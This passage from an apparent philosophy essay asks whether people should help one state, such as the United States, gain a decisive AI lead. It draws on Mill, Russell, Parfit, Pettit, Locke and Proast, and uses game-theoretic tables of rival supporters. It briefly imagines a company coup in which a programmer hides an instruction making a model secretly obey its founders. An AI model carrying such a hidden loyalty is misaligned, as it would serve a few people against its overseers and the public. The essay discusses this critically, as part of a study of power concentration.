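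A more careful consequentialist could accept the parallels in principle and still support a strict rule against seizing power because of one's own good intentions. The people who broke such a rule would mostly be those who had misjudged themselves, so the world would probably go better if nobody made exceptions. But a rule of backing whichever state you judge most benevolent must also be assessed by what would happen if everyone followed it, and people in rival states may all use it to back their own.

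### Blaming the facts

The supporter can instead say that empires and dictators don't satisfy the premises about knowledge and restraint. Imperial rulers didn't understand the people they governed and had little reason to treat them well. This is largely true, and Mill himself provides much of the evidence.

However, his doubts also apply to an AI lead. A Kenyan can't vote in American elections, and most American voters know little about Kenya. American companies operating there would have lobbyists in Washington, much as the settlers had friends in London. To use this reply, a supporter has to explain why a state with great power over foreigners would now be better informed and better restrained than Britain was. AI could help the state become better informed, but it wouldn't make an American president answerable to Kenyans.

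History should also lower our confidence, before we look at the details, in any claim that someone should hold unchecked power over others for those people's good. If, say, one in five such claims is true, evidence that is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false raises its probability only to 43 percent. The claim that one state's lead would be better than another's is more modest. If we start at 50 percent, evidence of the same strength raises the probability to 75 percent. So given the historical record, it can often be reasonable to prefer one state's lead to another's, but very rarely to trust any state with a decisive strategic advantage.

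Russell's case limits this reply further. He was probably right about which state was better, so knowing more about the character of the two governments would not have fixed what was wrong with his policy.

### Favouring a lead without approving conquest

A person can want a state to lead in AI without wanting it to rule other countries. In 1910, someone could want Britain to have a stronger navy than Germany and still disapprove of British rule in India. Similarly, an engineer can hope that the United States keeps better models than China for the next ten years and oppose any attempt to use them to dictate to other countries.

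This answer is good when the lead is modest, but it gets weaker as the lead grows, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could impose its will on everyone whether or not it called this conquest. If supporters say that an AI lead will bring only moderate influence, the parallel with empire fails, but there is also much less reason to back any state. If they say instead that the leader may determine how everyone lives, then by backing a state they are helping to choose a ruler.

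People who favour a lead may also start to favour using it. Within about two months, Russell went from describing how the United States might use its atomic monopoly to recommending an ultimatum. By November 1948 he was saying that the Western alliance must "impose itself upon the whole world" and stay uniquely powerful until it had educated the world into "a unified sanity", an aim close to Mill's hopes for India. Some plans for superintelligence have a similar structure. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer its adversaries a deal once its victory was certain. The deal is gentler than Russell's ultimatum, but the adversaries would know that they could not safely refuse it.

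The temptation is hard to avoid because, as Nicolson pointed out, a monopoly on a terrible weapon keeps the peace only if others believe its owner would use it, and a peaceful country would have scruples about using it. A state that had no intention of coercing anyone might therefore get little of the protection its supporters hoped for. So a supporter who relies on the difference between leading and ruling should say how large a lead they want, and should stop helping if the lead grows larger than that.

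### Constraints on means

Many people think the company's coup would be wrong even if it went well. They can accept the argument's first six premises and reject the coup under premise 7, but they need a constraint that rules out the coup without also ruling out backing a state. Three plausible constraints have quite different effects.

| Constraint | Bloodless company coup | Colonial conquest | Russell's ultimatum | Helping a state get a decisive strategic advantage |
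|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't kill, or threaten to kill, except in defence | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, if the state wouldn't use force |
| Don't take power from a lawful government at home | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Don't help anyone dominate other people | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A constraint against killing is the easiest to defend, but a coup carried out by AI might kill nobody. It is also unclear how far the constraint covers threats. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that it can sometimes be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do, such as when the threat will work and nobody will have to carry it out. That might excuse a bluff, but Russell wasn't recommending one, so the constraint applies to his proposal.

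A constraint against overthrowing lawful governments forbids the coup and permits nearly all ordinary support. But it seems too convenient, because an empire can also be lawful at home. British rule in India was lawful in Britain, and Parliament debated it regularly. If a coup is wrong because some people take control of others who have no say in it, a state that does this to foreigners commits much the same wrong, even if its own citizens voted for it. The supporter could answer that a coup also breaks promises and destroys institutions that citizens rely on. That does make the coup worse, but it doesn't make the treatment of foreigners acceptable.

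The constraint against domination best explains what the coup and the empire have in common. People are dominated when a power could interfere with them at will, whether or not it does, so the company's good intentions are no excuse. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage would dominate everyone else. If the constraint is strong enough to forbid the bloodless coup, it also forbids backing a state, however benevolent, in order to give it that advantage.

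A supporter might reply that an engineer only contributes to what a government later does, and that we are less responsible for other people's acts than for our own. This defends someone who improves a model's medical knowledge without knowing that the government will use it for anything else, but not someone who takes the job in order to give the state supremacy. Coups also consist mostly of small contributions, such as the work of the programmer who hides the instruction to obey the founders.

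Another possible reply is that backing the better state prevents a worse one from dominating everyone. If the constraint requires us to minimise domination, this might justify backing the better state, but the company could then use the same excuse against a president it considered dangerous. If the constraint forbids each of us to take part in domination, neither excuse works, and we may have to let a worse state win when we could have stopped it. Most people would probably want an exception for extreme cases, where the worse outcome is terrible, nearly certain and otherwise unavoidable. The contest between the United States and China in 2026 doesn't meet that standard, because nobody can be nearly certain that either will dominate the other, and a comparison that justifies only 60 to 70 percent confidence is too weak.

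Much of what counts as backing is permissible even under this constraint. Protecting a laboratory against theft, or working to keep its country slightly ahead, needn't put anyone in a position to dominate the rest of the world. Export controls are harder to assess. A government that refuses to sell its own chips is withholding a benefit, which most moral views allow. If it punishes companies in other countries for selling theirs, it is coercing people who have done nothing to threaten it, and it needs a stronger justification. Sabotaging a rival's data centres would need an even stronger justification.

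An engineer who accepts the constraint could therefore take a job in an American laboratory, but should refuse to build a model that secretly obeys the company's founders or the president.

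## When rival states use the same argument

Citizens of rival states can all accept the case for backing the most benevolent state and still support different ones. An American who cares equally about everyone may conclude that the United States would use an AI lead best, while a Chinese citizen with the same concern concludes that China would. Both may be sincere and willing to switch sides if the character of the two governments were reversed. But if enough people in each country act on their conclusion, both groups may consider the result worse than if nobody had acted.

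### Two groups of sincere supporters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each group estimates how good each outcome would be for everyone in the world, and rates its own state's lead at 80, the other state's lead at 50, and a catastrophe at 0. If neither group backs its state, each state has a 50 percent chance of leading and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. If only one group does, its state's chance rises to 70 percent and the risk to 15 percent. If both do, their efforts cancel out, leaving each state's chance at 50 percent, but the risk rises to 20 percent.

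| | Chinese supporters hold back | Chinese supporters back China |
|---|---|---|
| American supporters hold back | Americans 58.5, Chinese 58.5 | Americans 50.2, Chinese 60.4 |
| American supporters back the United States | Americans 60.4, Chinese 50.2 | Americans 52, Chinese 52 |

Whatever the Chinese supporters do, the American supporters expect a better result if they back the United States. If the Chinese supporters hold back, the Americans expect 60.4 instead of 58.5, and if the Chinese supporters back China, they expect 52 instead of 50.2. The Chinese supporters reason the same way about China. So both groups back their own state and get a result they value at 52, although both would have preferred the 58.5 from both holding back.

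This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. The difference is that each prisoner cares about his own sentence, while the supporters all want what is best for everyone, and their numbers are conflicting estimates of the same thing. A Kenyan who thinks either state's lead would be worth 65 would see all of the backing as harmful, because she would value the result at 58.5 if neither group acts, about 55 if one does, and 52 if both do.

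### Where the fault lies

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person is certain to achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. Self-interest is self-defeating in this way for the prisoners, and Parfit argues that much of ordinary morality is too. Suppose that two parents who can't communicate can each save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. If both save their own, both children suffer the greater harm. National partiality can be self-defeating in the same way, because governments that each give priority to their own citizens can leave the citizens of every country worse off.

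An agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims. If our acts together produce the best possible outcome, none of us could have improved on it by acting differently, so all of us must have been following the theory. Parfit concludes that such a theory can't be directly collectively self-defeating. He extends this to theories that combine several principles, for example about happiness, coercion and just distribution, as long as the principles tell us to agree on which outcomes are better. (Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, disputes the general claim that morality can never defeat itself in this way.)

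If Parfit is right, equal concern for everyone can't by itself explain the bad result in the table. The two groups must differ in their beliefs or their values. If they differ only in their beliefs, for instance about whether China would leave weaker countries alone, then at least one group is mistaken. In Parfit's sense, people follow a theory successfully when they do what in fact best achieves its aims, so the mistaken group is trying to follow impartialism and failing.

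Suppose instead that they agree on the facts, but the Americans give more weight to free argument and the Chinese to order and the relief of poverty. Thomas Nagel observed in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* (1987) that political opponents often disagree about what impartiality requires. Both groups' aims are still agent-neutral. But the instruction "do what is best for everyone by your own standards" gives different people different aims, just as "look after your own child" does, and can be self-defeating for the same reason.

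Even people who agree about everything can fail to reach the best outcome. Parfit describes a case in which two people each do the best they can given what the other is doing, but could reach a better outcome if both changed at once. Similarly, two governments in a trust dilemma may both race, although each would rather stop if the other did. In this case the theory directs them neither towards the best outcome nor away from it.

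One of Parfit's solutions to ordinary dilemmas is altruism. Two prisoners who cared equally about both sentences would stay silent. The supporters in the table are already fully altruistic and back their own states because of it, so they need a different solution.

### Only one side is right

An American supporter can reply that the Chinese supporters are wrong, and that other people's false beliefs don't refute a true premise. If an American lead is worth 80 and a Chinese lead 50, then even while the Chinese supporters back China, her group improves the result from 50.2 to 52 by backing the United States. The Chinese supporters' mistake causes the whole loss. If two doctors follow the rule "give the treatment the patient needs" and one misdiagnoses the patient, neither the rule nor the other doctor is at fault.

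Jonas Proast, an Anglican clergyman, said much the same about religion in the late seventeenth century. He thought rulers could use force to bring people to the true religion. The philosopher John Locke objected that every ruler who believed his religion was true would then use force on its behalf. Proast replied in *A Second Letter to the Author of the Three Letters for Toleration* (1704) that he had never allowed this, and that nobody has a right to use force for a false religion, however firmly he has persuaded himself that it is true.

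Proast also required that a ruler have "just and sufficient grounds" for his belief. In *A Fourth Letter for Toleration*, Locke asked who was to judge whether the grounds were sufficient. If each ruler judges for himself, the requirement excludes nobody, because, as Locke had written in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), "everyone is orthodox to himself".

Although Proast was right about the logic, Locke was right about what would happen. Parfit distinguishes what we should all do if we would all succeed from what each of us should do given that we are often uncertain and some people will act wrongly. "Back the most benevolent state" may be good advice of the first kind. But people can act on it only by backing the state they believe is most benevolent, so as practical advice it has to allow for mistakes, including their own.

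### If everyone followed the same principle

A rule consequentialist judges a principle by the effects of its general adoption, including the harm done by people who misapply it. Suppose everyone backs whichever state they judge most benevolent. If people in both countries pick the better state, only that state gets support, and the result is worth 60.4. If each group picks its own country, the result is worth 52. General restraint is worth 58.5, so the principle beats it only if both groups would pick the better state more than about 78 percent of the time. That seems very unlikely, given how readily people think well of their own country.

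One objection is that the other side may not hold back, and a group that holds back alone gets 50.2, the worst result by its own values. A rule consequentialist can answer with a conditional rule, like the one Parfit proposes for poor fishermen who are overfishing to feed their children. Each fisherman can feed his own children slightly better by catching more, but all the children will eat much worse if nobody limits his catch. Parfit suggests that each should limit his catch if he believes that enough others will. "Enough" means the smallest number of fishermen who, by limiting their catch together, would leave their own children better off than if nobody had.

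The equivalent rule in AI is to hold back if you have good reason to believe that enough people on the other side will too. Under this rule, an American doesn't have to hold back while Chinese laboratories race ahead, but she should find out whether they would stop if American laboratories did, and be ready to stop herself.

Kantians ask whether you could rationally will that everyone act as you plan to. An American who wants what is best for everyone could hardly will that everyone back the state they judge most benevolent if she expects this to produce 52 instead of 58.5. But the answer depends on how she describes her act. If she describes it as helping the state that really is most benevolent, she can will that everyone do the same, because she thinks they would all then help the United States.

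Nagel discusses a similar problem, in which a Catholic who wants to restrict Protestant worship could describe this as promoting the true faith, promoting the Catholic faith, or preventing people from practising their religion. Protestants would reject the first description as false. They could accept the second as true but would see no value in promoting Catholicism. Nagel chooses the third because people on both sides might accept it as true and give it similar importance. He argues that, seen from outside, an appeal to the truth of our beliefs is merely an appeal to our beliefs, unless we can justify them from a more impersonal standpoint. By this standard, the American's action counts as helping the state she judges best to gain power over people who judge otherwise, and she would not want everyone to do that.

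Nagel thinks people can keep their beliefs, but that justifying the use of political power takes more than justifying a belief. He sees no objection to giving people what you consider a benefit, as long as it does them no harm by their own standards. So his argument counts heavily against helping a state towards a decisive strategic advantage, but hardly at all against improving its medical models. Nagel later had doubts about the argument, and it does seem odd to treat well-supported evidence of a danger as mere opinion. But the argument gives the American a useful task, which is to look for evidence that people in China could check for themselves.

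### Disagreeing with someone equally well informed

The American supporter may also have to become less confident when she learns that sensible, well-informed people in China disagree with her. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been equally reliable in the past, but this time one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should now be about equally confident in the two answers. Neither can use their own answer as evidence that the other made a mistake, because the calculation behind it is in dispute.

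Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the same conclusion with an example of two equally good judges who often disagree about which horse won a race. If each could reasonably be 70 percent confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after many disagreements each could conclude that they were the better judge without having checked a single result, which is absurd.

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, thinks that if you have in fact weighed the evidence correctly, you may stay confident even when someone equally able and informed disagrees. You needn't think you are the better judge in general, since two equally good chess players don't always draw. Kelly also points out that agreement can be an accident. If a tyrant killed everyone who rejected a view, the resulting agreement would not be evidence for it.

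Americans can fairly use Kelly's tyrant example to discount agreement among people whose government censors its critics, but not to discount the view of a Chinese engineer who has lived in both countries and read widely in both languages. Kelly's main claim is less helpful here, because both the American and the Chinese supporter will think they weighed the evidence correctly. Christensen notes that we can discount a mother's certainty that her son is the best violinist in his school, because people tend to overrate their own children. People tend to overrate their own countries too, so if the American discounts the Chinese supporter's opinion for this reason, she has to discount her own as well.

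Elga argues that people don't always have to give an opponent's opinion equal weight. His example is Ann and Beth, friends with opposite politics who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights, and when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants. Because of these other disagreements, Ann expects Beth to be wrong about abortion even when she sets aside her own reasoning about it, so she doesn't have to give Beth's opinion equal weight. An American and a Chinese citizen may similarly disagree about elections, censorship and Taiwan. But national bias probably affects their views on those questions as well, so Elga's argument is much less convincing in their case. They could learn more from people who favour the other country over their own, since national bias can't explain those opinions.

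The economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start with the same probabilities, update them correctly and have common knowledge of each other's opinions can't disagree. Kelly points out that starting with the same probabilities amounts to agreeing in advance on what any piece of evidence would show. The two supporters almost certainly don't have that agreement, but they could reach some of it by writing down together, rather than separately, what would change their rankings.

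Disagreement matters more when other people bear the risk. Christensen describes two doctors who have seen the same evidence about a dying patient. One is 65 percent confident in a theory that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is only 35 percent confident in it. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to go ahead with the treatment while admitting that her colleague's opinion is just as reasonable. Someone who backs a state even though this raises the risk of catastrophe is in a similar position, except that the risk falls on everyone instead of one patient.

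Lower confidence also changes the table, which assumes that supporters are certain their own state is better. If both groups are only 70 percent confident and the Chinese hold back, the Americans value the result at 57.3 when they back their own state and 58.5 when they don't. If the Chinese back China, those values fall to 52 and 53.2. The Americans should therefore hold back whatever the Chinese do. The same is true for the Chinese, so both groups avoid the race without needing an agreement.

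With these numbers, backing is worthwhile only for people more than about 82 percent confident. If each group's backing adds one percentage point of risk instead of five, that threshold falls to about 56 percent. The evidence on the United States and China supports 60 to 70 percent confidence, so an American supporter should back her country if the added risk is one point, but not if it is five.

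### Compromise

Even supporters who stay certain have reason to make a deal, because both groups value the deal at 58.5 and the race at 52. The deal doesn't require them to agree on which state is better or to give the two states equal chances. Suppose the United States would have an 80 percent chance of winning an all-out race. American supporters would then value the race at 59.2 and refuse a deal with equal chances, which they value at 58.5. But if a deal kept the odds at 80 percent and halved the risk of catastrophe to 10 percent, they would value it at 66.6. Chinese supporters would value that deal at 50.4 and the race at 44.8, so both groups would gain from the deal.

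The Chinese supporters would even accept a guaranteed American lead in return for the lower risk, since they would value that outcome at 45. They are this flexible because they think an American lead would still be fairly good for the world. If enmity made them think an American lead as bad as extinction, they would insist on keeping at least an 18 percent chance of a Chinese lead, nearly all of the 20 percent they started with.

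Impartial people have an unusual reason to cheat on such a deal. In the original example, once the Chinese supporters have held back, an American who secretly breaks the agreement improves the result, in her own estimate, from 58.5 to 60.4. A selfish person who breaks a promise may feel guilty, but this American would think she was helping everyone, including the people she had deceived. The agreement therefore needs either inspections or people who keep their promises even when breaking them seems better for the world. Parfit lists trustworthiness and altruism as separate solutions, and this case shows why we need both.

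Mutual restraint is also easier when the parties will meet again. Parfit doubted that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was a true prisoner's dilemma. Each could do research in secret, but each could see much of what the other produced and deployed, and they faced similar decisions repeatedly. Restraint by one could therefore lead to restraint by the other. On the table's figures, holding back is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the other side holds back by more than about 22 percentage points.

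A government can reasonably hope to have that much influence on its rival, but an engineer can't. If she resigns from a laboratory in San Francisco, engineers in Shenzhen will carry on as before. Parfit thinks this is why true dilemmas are much more common among large groups. She could instead sign a pledge to stop once a certain number of engineers in the other country have promised the same, which would require little of her until it took effect. But Chinese engineers may not be free to sign, and she would have no easy way to check that they had kept their word.

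Impartial supporters of each state's lead don't control either government, and they may find it hard to convince each other that they are impartial, because a propagandist would also say "Our lead would be best for you too." They could be more persuasive by proposing a concession that their own side would rather not make, such as giving access to foreign inspectors.

Their governments have at least begun to talk. Besides the hotline for AI incidents, they agreed at their September summit to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs,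 though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries. These agreements don't limit what either country can build, but in regular meetings each government can offer to hold back if the other does, and impartial supporters in both countries could press for such an offer.

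## Whether good treatment without consent is enough

A state could use its AI lead for everyone's benefit and still wrong the people it helps, if they have no control over what it does. If the leading state supplied Kenya with medicine that cured malaria, threatened nobody and kept its promises for 50 years, Kenyans might still object that it could have withdrawn the medicine at any time and they could have done nothing about it. Better evidence of the state's good character wouldn't answer this objection, which is about Kenyans' lack of control over the state.

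### The kindly master

Philip Pettit gave the best-known version of this objection in *Republicanism* (1997). He describes a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, this slave is free. Pettit thinks he isn't, because he keeps his liberties only as long as his master stays kind.

On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, that is, without having to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. The kindly master dominates even if he never interferes, because he still has the power to. A judge who fines you under a law that you can appeal against and vote to change interferes with your choices but doesn't dominate you.

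Pettit also argues that if freedom were only the absence of interference, a slave could become freer by flattering his master. This seems absurd, since needing to flatter someone is usually a sign that you aren't free. Government ministers do something similar when they praise a powerful president in the hope of lower tariffs.

Consent doesn't remove domination. Someone who sells himself into slavery consents when he signs, but afterwards he is as much in his master's power as any other slave. Pettit therefore requires a permanent and effective way to contest power, which a single act of agreement can't provide. Even a treaty that every government had signed would not meet this standard if it left the leading state free to do as it liked.

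Pettit extended the argument to states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). Even an excellent democratic government can't keep its citizens free if a foreign power can overrule it at will. Joseph Priestley made much the same point about the American colonies in the eighteenth century. British taxes on the colonists were small, but if Parliament could take one penny from them without their agreement, it could also take their last penny. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit's test for relations between peoples is whether their representatives can talk frankly to each other without fear or deference.

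Pettit makes this claim only for states that effectively represent their people, so a dictatorship has a weaker complaint about foreign domination than a democracy does. But people in China could still complain on their own behalf. If the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, they would be living under two governments they couldn't control, their own and that of the United States, unless their own fell.

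Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, reply that a master's power reduces freedom only because it makes interference more likely. Canada is a useful test case. The United States has been strong enough to overrun it for more than a century, but few Canadians worried about this until late 2024, when Donald Trump began calling their country the 51st state. Carter and Kramer could say that Canadians became less free at that point because interference had become more likely, while Pettit could say that Trump had only drawn attention to a power the United States already had.

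Canadians' reaction fits Carter and Kramer's view better. But even on their view, a decisive strategic advantage that lasted for decades would seriously threaten freedom, because a bad government would probably inherit it eventually.

Another critic, Thomas Simpson, argues that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense, because enough of your neighbours could always join together and overpower you. This is a good reason to treat domination as a matter of degree. Your neighbours would have to organise, and some of them would probably refuse. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would need no help from anyone abroad, and it would need very little at home if AI did the work of its soldiers and officials.

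### Equal welfare and equal respect

People who count everyone equally can disagree about whether a kind but uncontrollable leader is acceptable. Some think impartiality means giving equal weight to each person's welfare. Others think it means giving each person equal respect, as someone with a right to run their own life and to hear reasons from anyone who wants to run it for them. Kant held a view of the second kind, and wrote in 1793 that the worst despotism imaginable is a government that treats its subjects as a father treats young children, deciding for them how they should be happy.

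Suppose that life under a benevolent leader would be worth 80 to everyone, and life under shared control 70, because negotiation is slow. Someone who cares about equal welfare will prefer the benevolent leader, while someone who cares about equal respect may prefer shared control. The ten points could matter a great deal. If negotiation delayed a vaccine and a million people died as a result, many of them would gladly have accepted the benevolent leader.

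A supporter who cares about welfare could count domination as a harm, and if they subtracted more than ten points for it, they would prefer shared control too. But this doesn't fully capture the other view. A father who takes over his adult daughter's bank account may invest her money better than she would, and she may be happier. Most people think he has still wronged her, and that a higher return wouldn't put it right.

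Respect allows people to stop others from causing serious danger. If the daughter were about to set fire to her building, her neighbours could restrain her without asking. A state that stops a foreign laboratory from building an AI that nobody can control may be acting more like the neighbours than like the father. But the neighbours may not then run the daughter's life, and they should expect to be restrained too if they start a fire. So equal respect could allow a leading state to enforce safety rules abroad, provided that it also followed them and wasn't the only judge of who had broken them.

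### Whether a worse leader would dominate more

Supporters of the more benevolent state can reply that its rival would also dominate people, and less kindly. They can argue that if some state is going to dominate everyone, we should back the outcome with the least domination. Pettit's theory partly supports this argument, because he treats freedom from domination as a goal to promote, not as a constraint that we may never breach.

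On Pettit's definition, better treatment alone doesn't reduce domination. If the United States and China had the same power over Kenya, and Kenyans had the same limited ability to contest it, the two would dominate Kenya equally, even if one treated Kenyans better. A supporter who wants the least domination should therefore back the state that outsiders could best restrain. The United States may do better by this standard because it depends on allies for its chips, and because foreigners can sometimes sue in its courts or persuade its voters. A large enough AI lead could weaken these restraints.

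The reply also assumes that somebody will end up dominating everyone. Suppose we score domination out of 100, with 100 if the worse state dominates, 80 if the better state does, and 20 if neither does. Suppose also that each state has a 20 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage if nobody backs the better state. Expected domination is then 48. If backing the better state raises its chance to 35 percent and lowers the worse state's to 15 percent, expected domination rises to 53, even though the worst outcome becomes less likely.

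On these numbers, backing the better state reduces domination only if it lowers the rival's chance of dominating by more than three percentage points for every point it lowers the chance that neither dominates. That could happen if a race to dominance were nearly over and one of the two states were almost certain to win. That situation doesn't resemble 2026, since both countries have nuclear weapons and their best models are months apart.

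### Backing with conditions

A supporter can try to answer the objection by backing a state only while it accepts certain conditions. If those conditions gave outsiders enough control over how the state used its lead, helping the state would no longer mean helping it dominate them.

The condition that most directly meets Pettit's objection is that the lead stay short of a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody can measure this precisely, but supporters could check, for example, whether rivals can still retaliate against an attack, or whether other countries could run their hospitals and power grids without the leader's systems. To keep to this condition, supporters would have to stop helping, and perhaps start helping others catch up, just when their own side was doing best. They would need to stop well before the limit, because a lead can keep growing without their help if AI is speeding up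 its own development.

Sharing the benefits is an easier condition for a leader to accept. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They contrast obstetric forceps with the modern seat belt. The Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons, developed the forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died for lack of them. Volvo introduced the seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers copy it without paying. The belt has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

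Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for their claim, based on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where people are born, the shared body of knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy. They admit that no single argument is enough. The human rights argument, for example, gets weaker as people's basic needs are met. If they are right overall, a leading state that shares the benefits of AI is giving people something it owes them and shouldn't expect obedience in return.

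Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish between a claim to benefit from AI and a claim to a say in governing it. They think people probably have both. A state could fully satisfy the first claim and still rule people without giving them a say.

How the leader shares the benefits also affects how much power it has over other countries. A Kenyan hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it if relations with the leader go bad, while one that uses the same model through an American company's servers could lose it overnight. Downloadable models therefore spread benefits and reduce domination, but they also shrink the lead and make misuse harder to prevent. A leader that wants to protect its lead will usually prefer to offer access through servers, which keeps others dependent on it.

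Giving other states a voice addresses that dependence only if they can change what the leader does. A master who asks for his slave's opinion but is free to ignore it still has the same power over him. India or Kenya might have a seat on a body that approves the release of the most powerful models, or a right to bring complaints to judges whom the leader hasn't chosen. A good test of such a body is whether it could decide against the leader on something the leader cared about. However, giving a vote to governments that don't represent their people may do little for the people they rule.

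The leader could also limit its own use of AI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei proposed that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda by democracies against their own people. He is less strict about swarms of autonomous weapons and AI that gives strategic advice, because democracies may need them for defence. His main worry is that these uses would leave "too few fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

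These limits mostly protect the leading state's own citizens. Amodei thinks democracies may use the same tools against autocracies, and wants their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" such governments from the inside. Helping Chinese readers get past the censors might respect them, because it gives them a choice they didn't have, but secret propaganda tries to make that choice for them. A limit that answered Pettit's objection would have to protect foreigners too, and they would need some way of finding out when the leader broke it.

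The last condition is that the leader makes a standing offer of cooperation, with published terms on which it would share control. Such an offer can fail because of the order of its steps. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after a system of inspection and control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed because each side was asking the other to take the risk of going first. An offer on AI would be more credible if both sides gave things up in small, matching steps, and if the leader would accept the same terms if it were in second place.

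### Review before and after the act

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, worked out how conditions like these might apply to military force. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), published the year after the invasion of Iraq, they argued that it can be right to use force against a grave threat to human rights before it becomes imminent. But they thought no state should decide alone when to do so, because a state can easily mistake its own interests for everyone's, or lie about its evidence.

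Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, a state that wanted to use preventive force would first have to make its case to the UN Security Council and agree to let an impartial body investigate afterwards. If the investigators found that the threat had not been real, the state would face a penalty, such as having to compensate the victims. If they found that the state had been right, the governments that had opposed it would have to share the costs. These rules would discourage states from exaggerating threats and discourage others from obstructing without good reason. Buchanan and Keohane also considered a fallback for cases where the Security Council failed to act, in which a coalition of democracies would decide under similar rules.

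We can adapt this to export controls on chips. Before imposing them, the United States would say publicly what harm it expected them to prevent, how long it needed them, and what it would do with the time they gained. Two years later, a panel it hadn't appointed would compare these statements with what had happened. If the United States had promised to use the time for safety but had used it to get further ahead, the controls would lapse and it would face a penalty. If its predictions had been right, countries that had refused to join the controls would owe something. Foreigners could then check the leader's claims of good intentions.

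The scheme fits AI imperfectly. The panel would have to review a lead repeatedly, because a lead grows a little every month, whereas an attack is a single event. Much of the evidence would be secret. And more than 20 years after Buchanan and Keohane published their proposal, no powerful state has agreed to anything like it, even for wars. The biggest difficulty is that a penalty after the event works only if somebody can still impose it on the leading state.

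### Why conditions bind least when the lead is greatest

A state will keep an inconvenient promise if it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. As a state's lead in AI grows, it gains more by breaking its promises, and everyone else becomes less able to punish it.

A simple model shows how quickly this could become a problem. Let L be the size of the lead, where 0 means level with the rival and 1 means a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the leader would gain 40 × L by breaking its conditions, and other countries could impose a penalty of 30 × (1 − L). The leader has a reason to keep its word only while L is below about 0.43. Doubling the penalty would raise that limit to 0.6. With the original penalty, the limit would be about 0.57 if the leader also valued keeping its promises at 10.

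At a lead of 1, the penalty is zero, however large it was to begin with. Only the leader's own scruples can then keep it to its word, and they would have to be worth at least 40. So a supporter who relies on conditions to make a decisive strategic advantage acceptable is again relying on the leader's benevolence.

Supporters also have trouble making a believable threat to withdraw their help. Suppose a win by the leader would be worth 80 to the world if it kept its conditions and 65 if it broke them, while a win by its rival would be worth 50. Even if the leader broke a condition, its supporters would still prefer it to the rival. The leader knows this and can ignore their complaints, much as a political party can neglect voters who would never consider the other side. The threat is more believable if supporters would shift their effort to shared control rather than to the rival, or if they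 threaten to withdraw only their most valuable kinds of help.

Setting up the penalty in advance also helps. Governments can write export controls that expire unless their allies vote to renew them. A leader could place some of its computing power in other countries, with equipment that lets the hosts switch it off. The United States accepted a similar limit between 1958 and 1963, when it stationed 60 Thor nuclear missiles in Britain under a "dual key" system that required officers from both countries to launch one. Britain had a veto over those missiles, but not over the rest of the American arsenal. A similar arrangement for AI would restrain the leader only if it covered most of the leader's computing power.

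### What supporters could withhold

Conditional support works best when the leader needs something that it can't easily get elsewhere.

| Supporter | What they could withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Votes, and public support for the policy | Elections are years apart and often turn on other issues |
| Researcher | Skilled work, including on secret projects | Other people can do the work, and increasingly AI can |
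| Company | Its best models and the staff who adapt them | The government can compel it or use a competitor |
| Third country | Chipmaking machines, minerals, data-centre sites, markets | The leader can retaliate or build its own supply |

Citizens have the most legitimate influence over their government, and a majority of them can replace it. But they can vote for foreigners' interests only if they know and care about those interests. Conditions on an AI lead would also have to compete with prices, jobs and every other election issue.

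Researchers can act sooner. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon then hired other companies to do the work. A government that had broken its conditions would probably do the same if the staff of one AI laboratory refused to help it. Researchers would have much more power if staff at all the leading laboratories refused together. This power is likely to shrink as AI takes over more of the research, so researchers who want conditions should ask for them soon.

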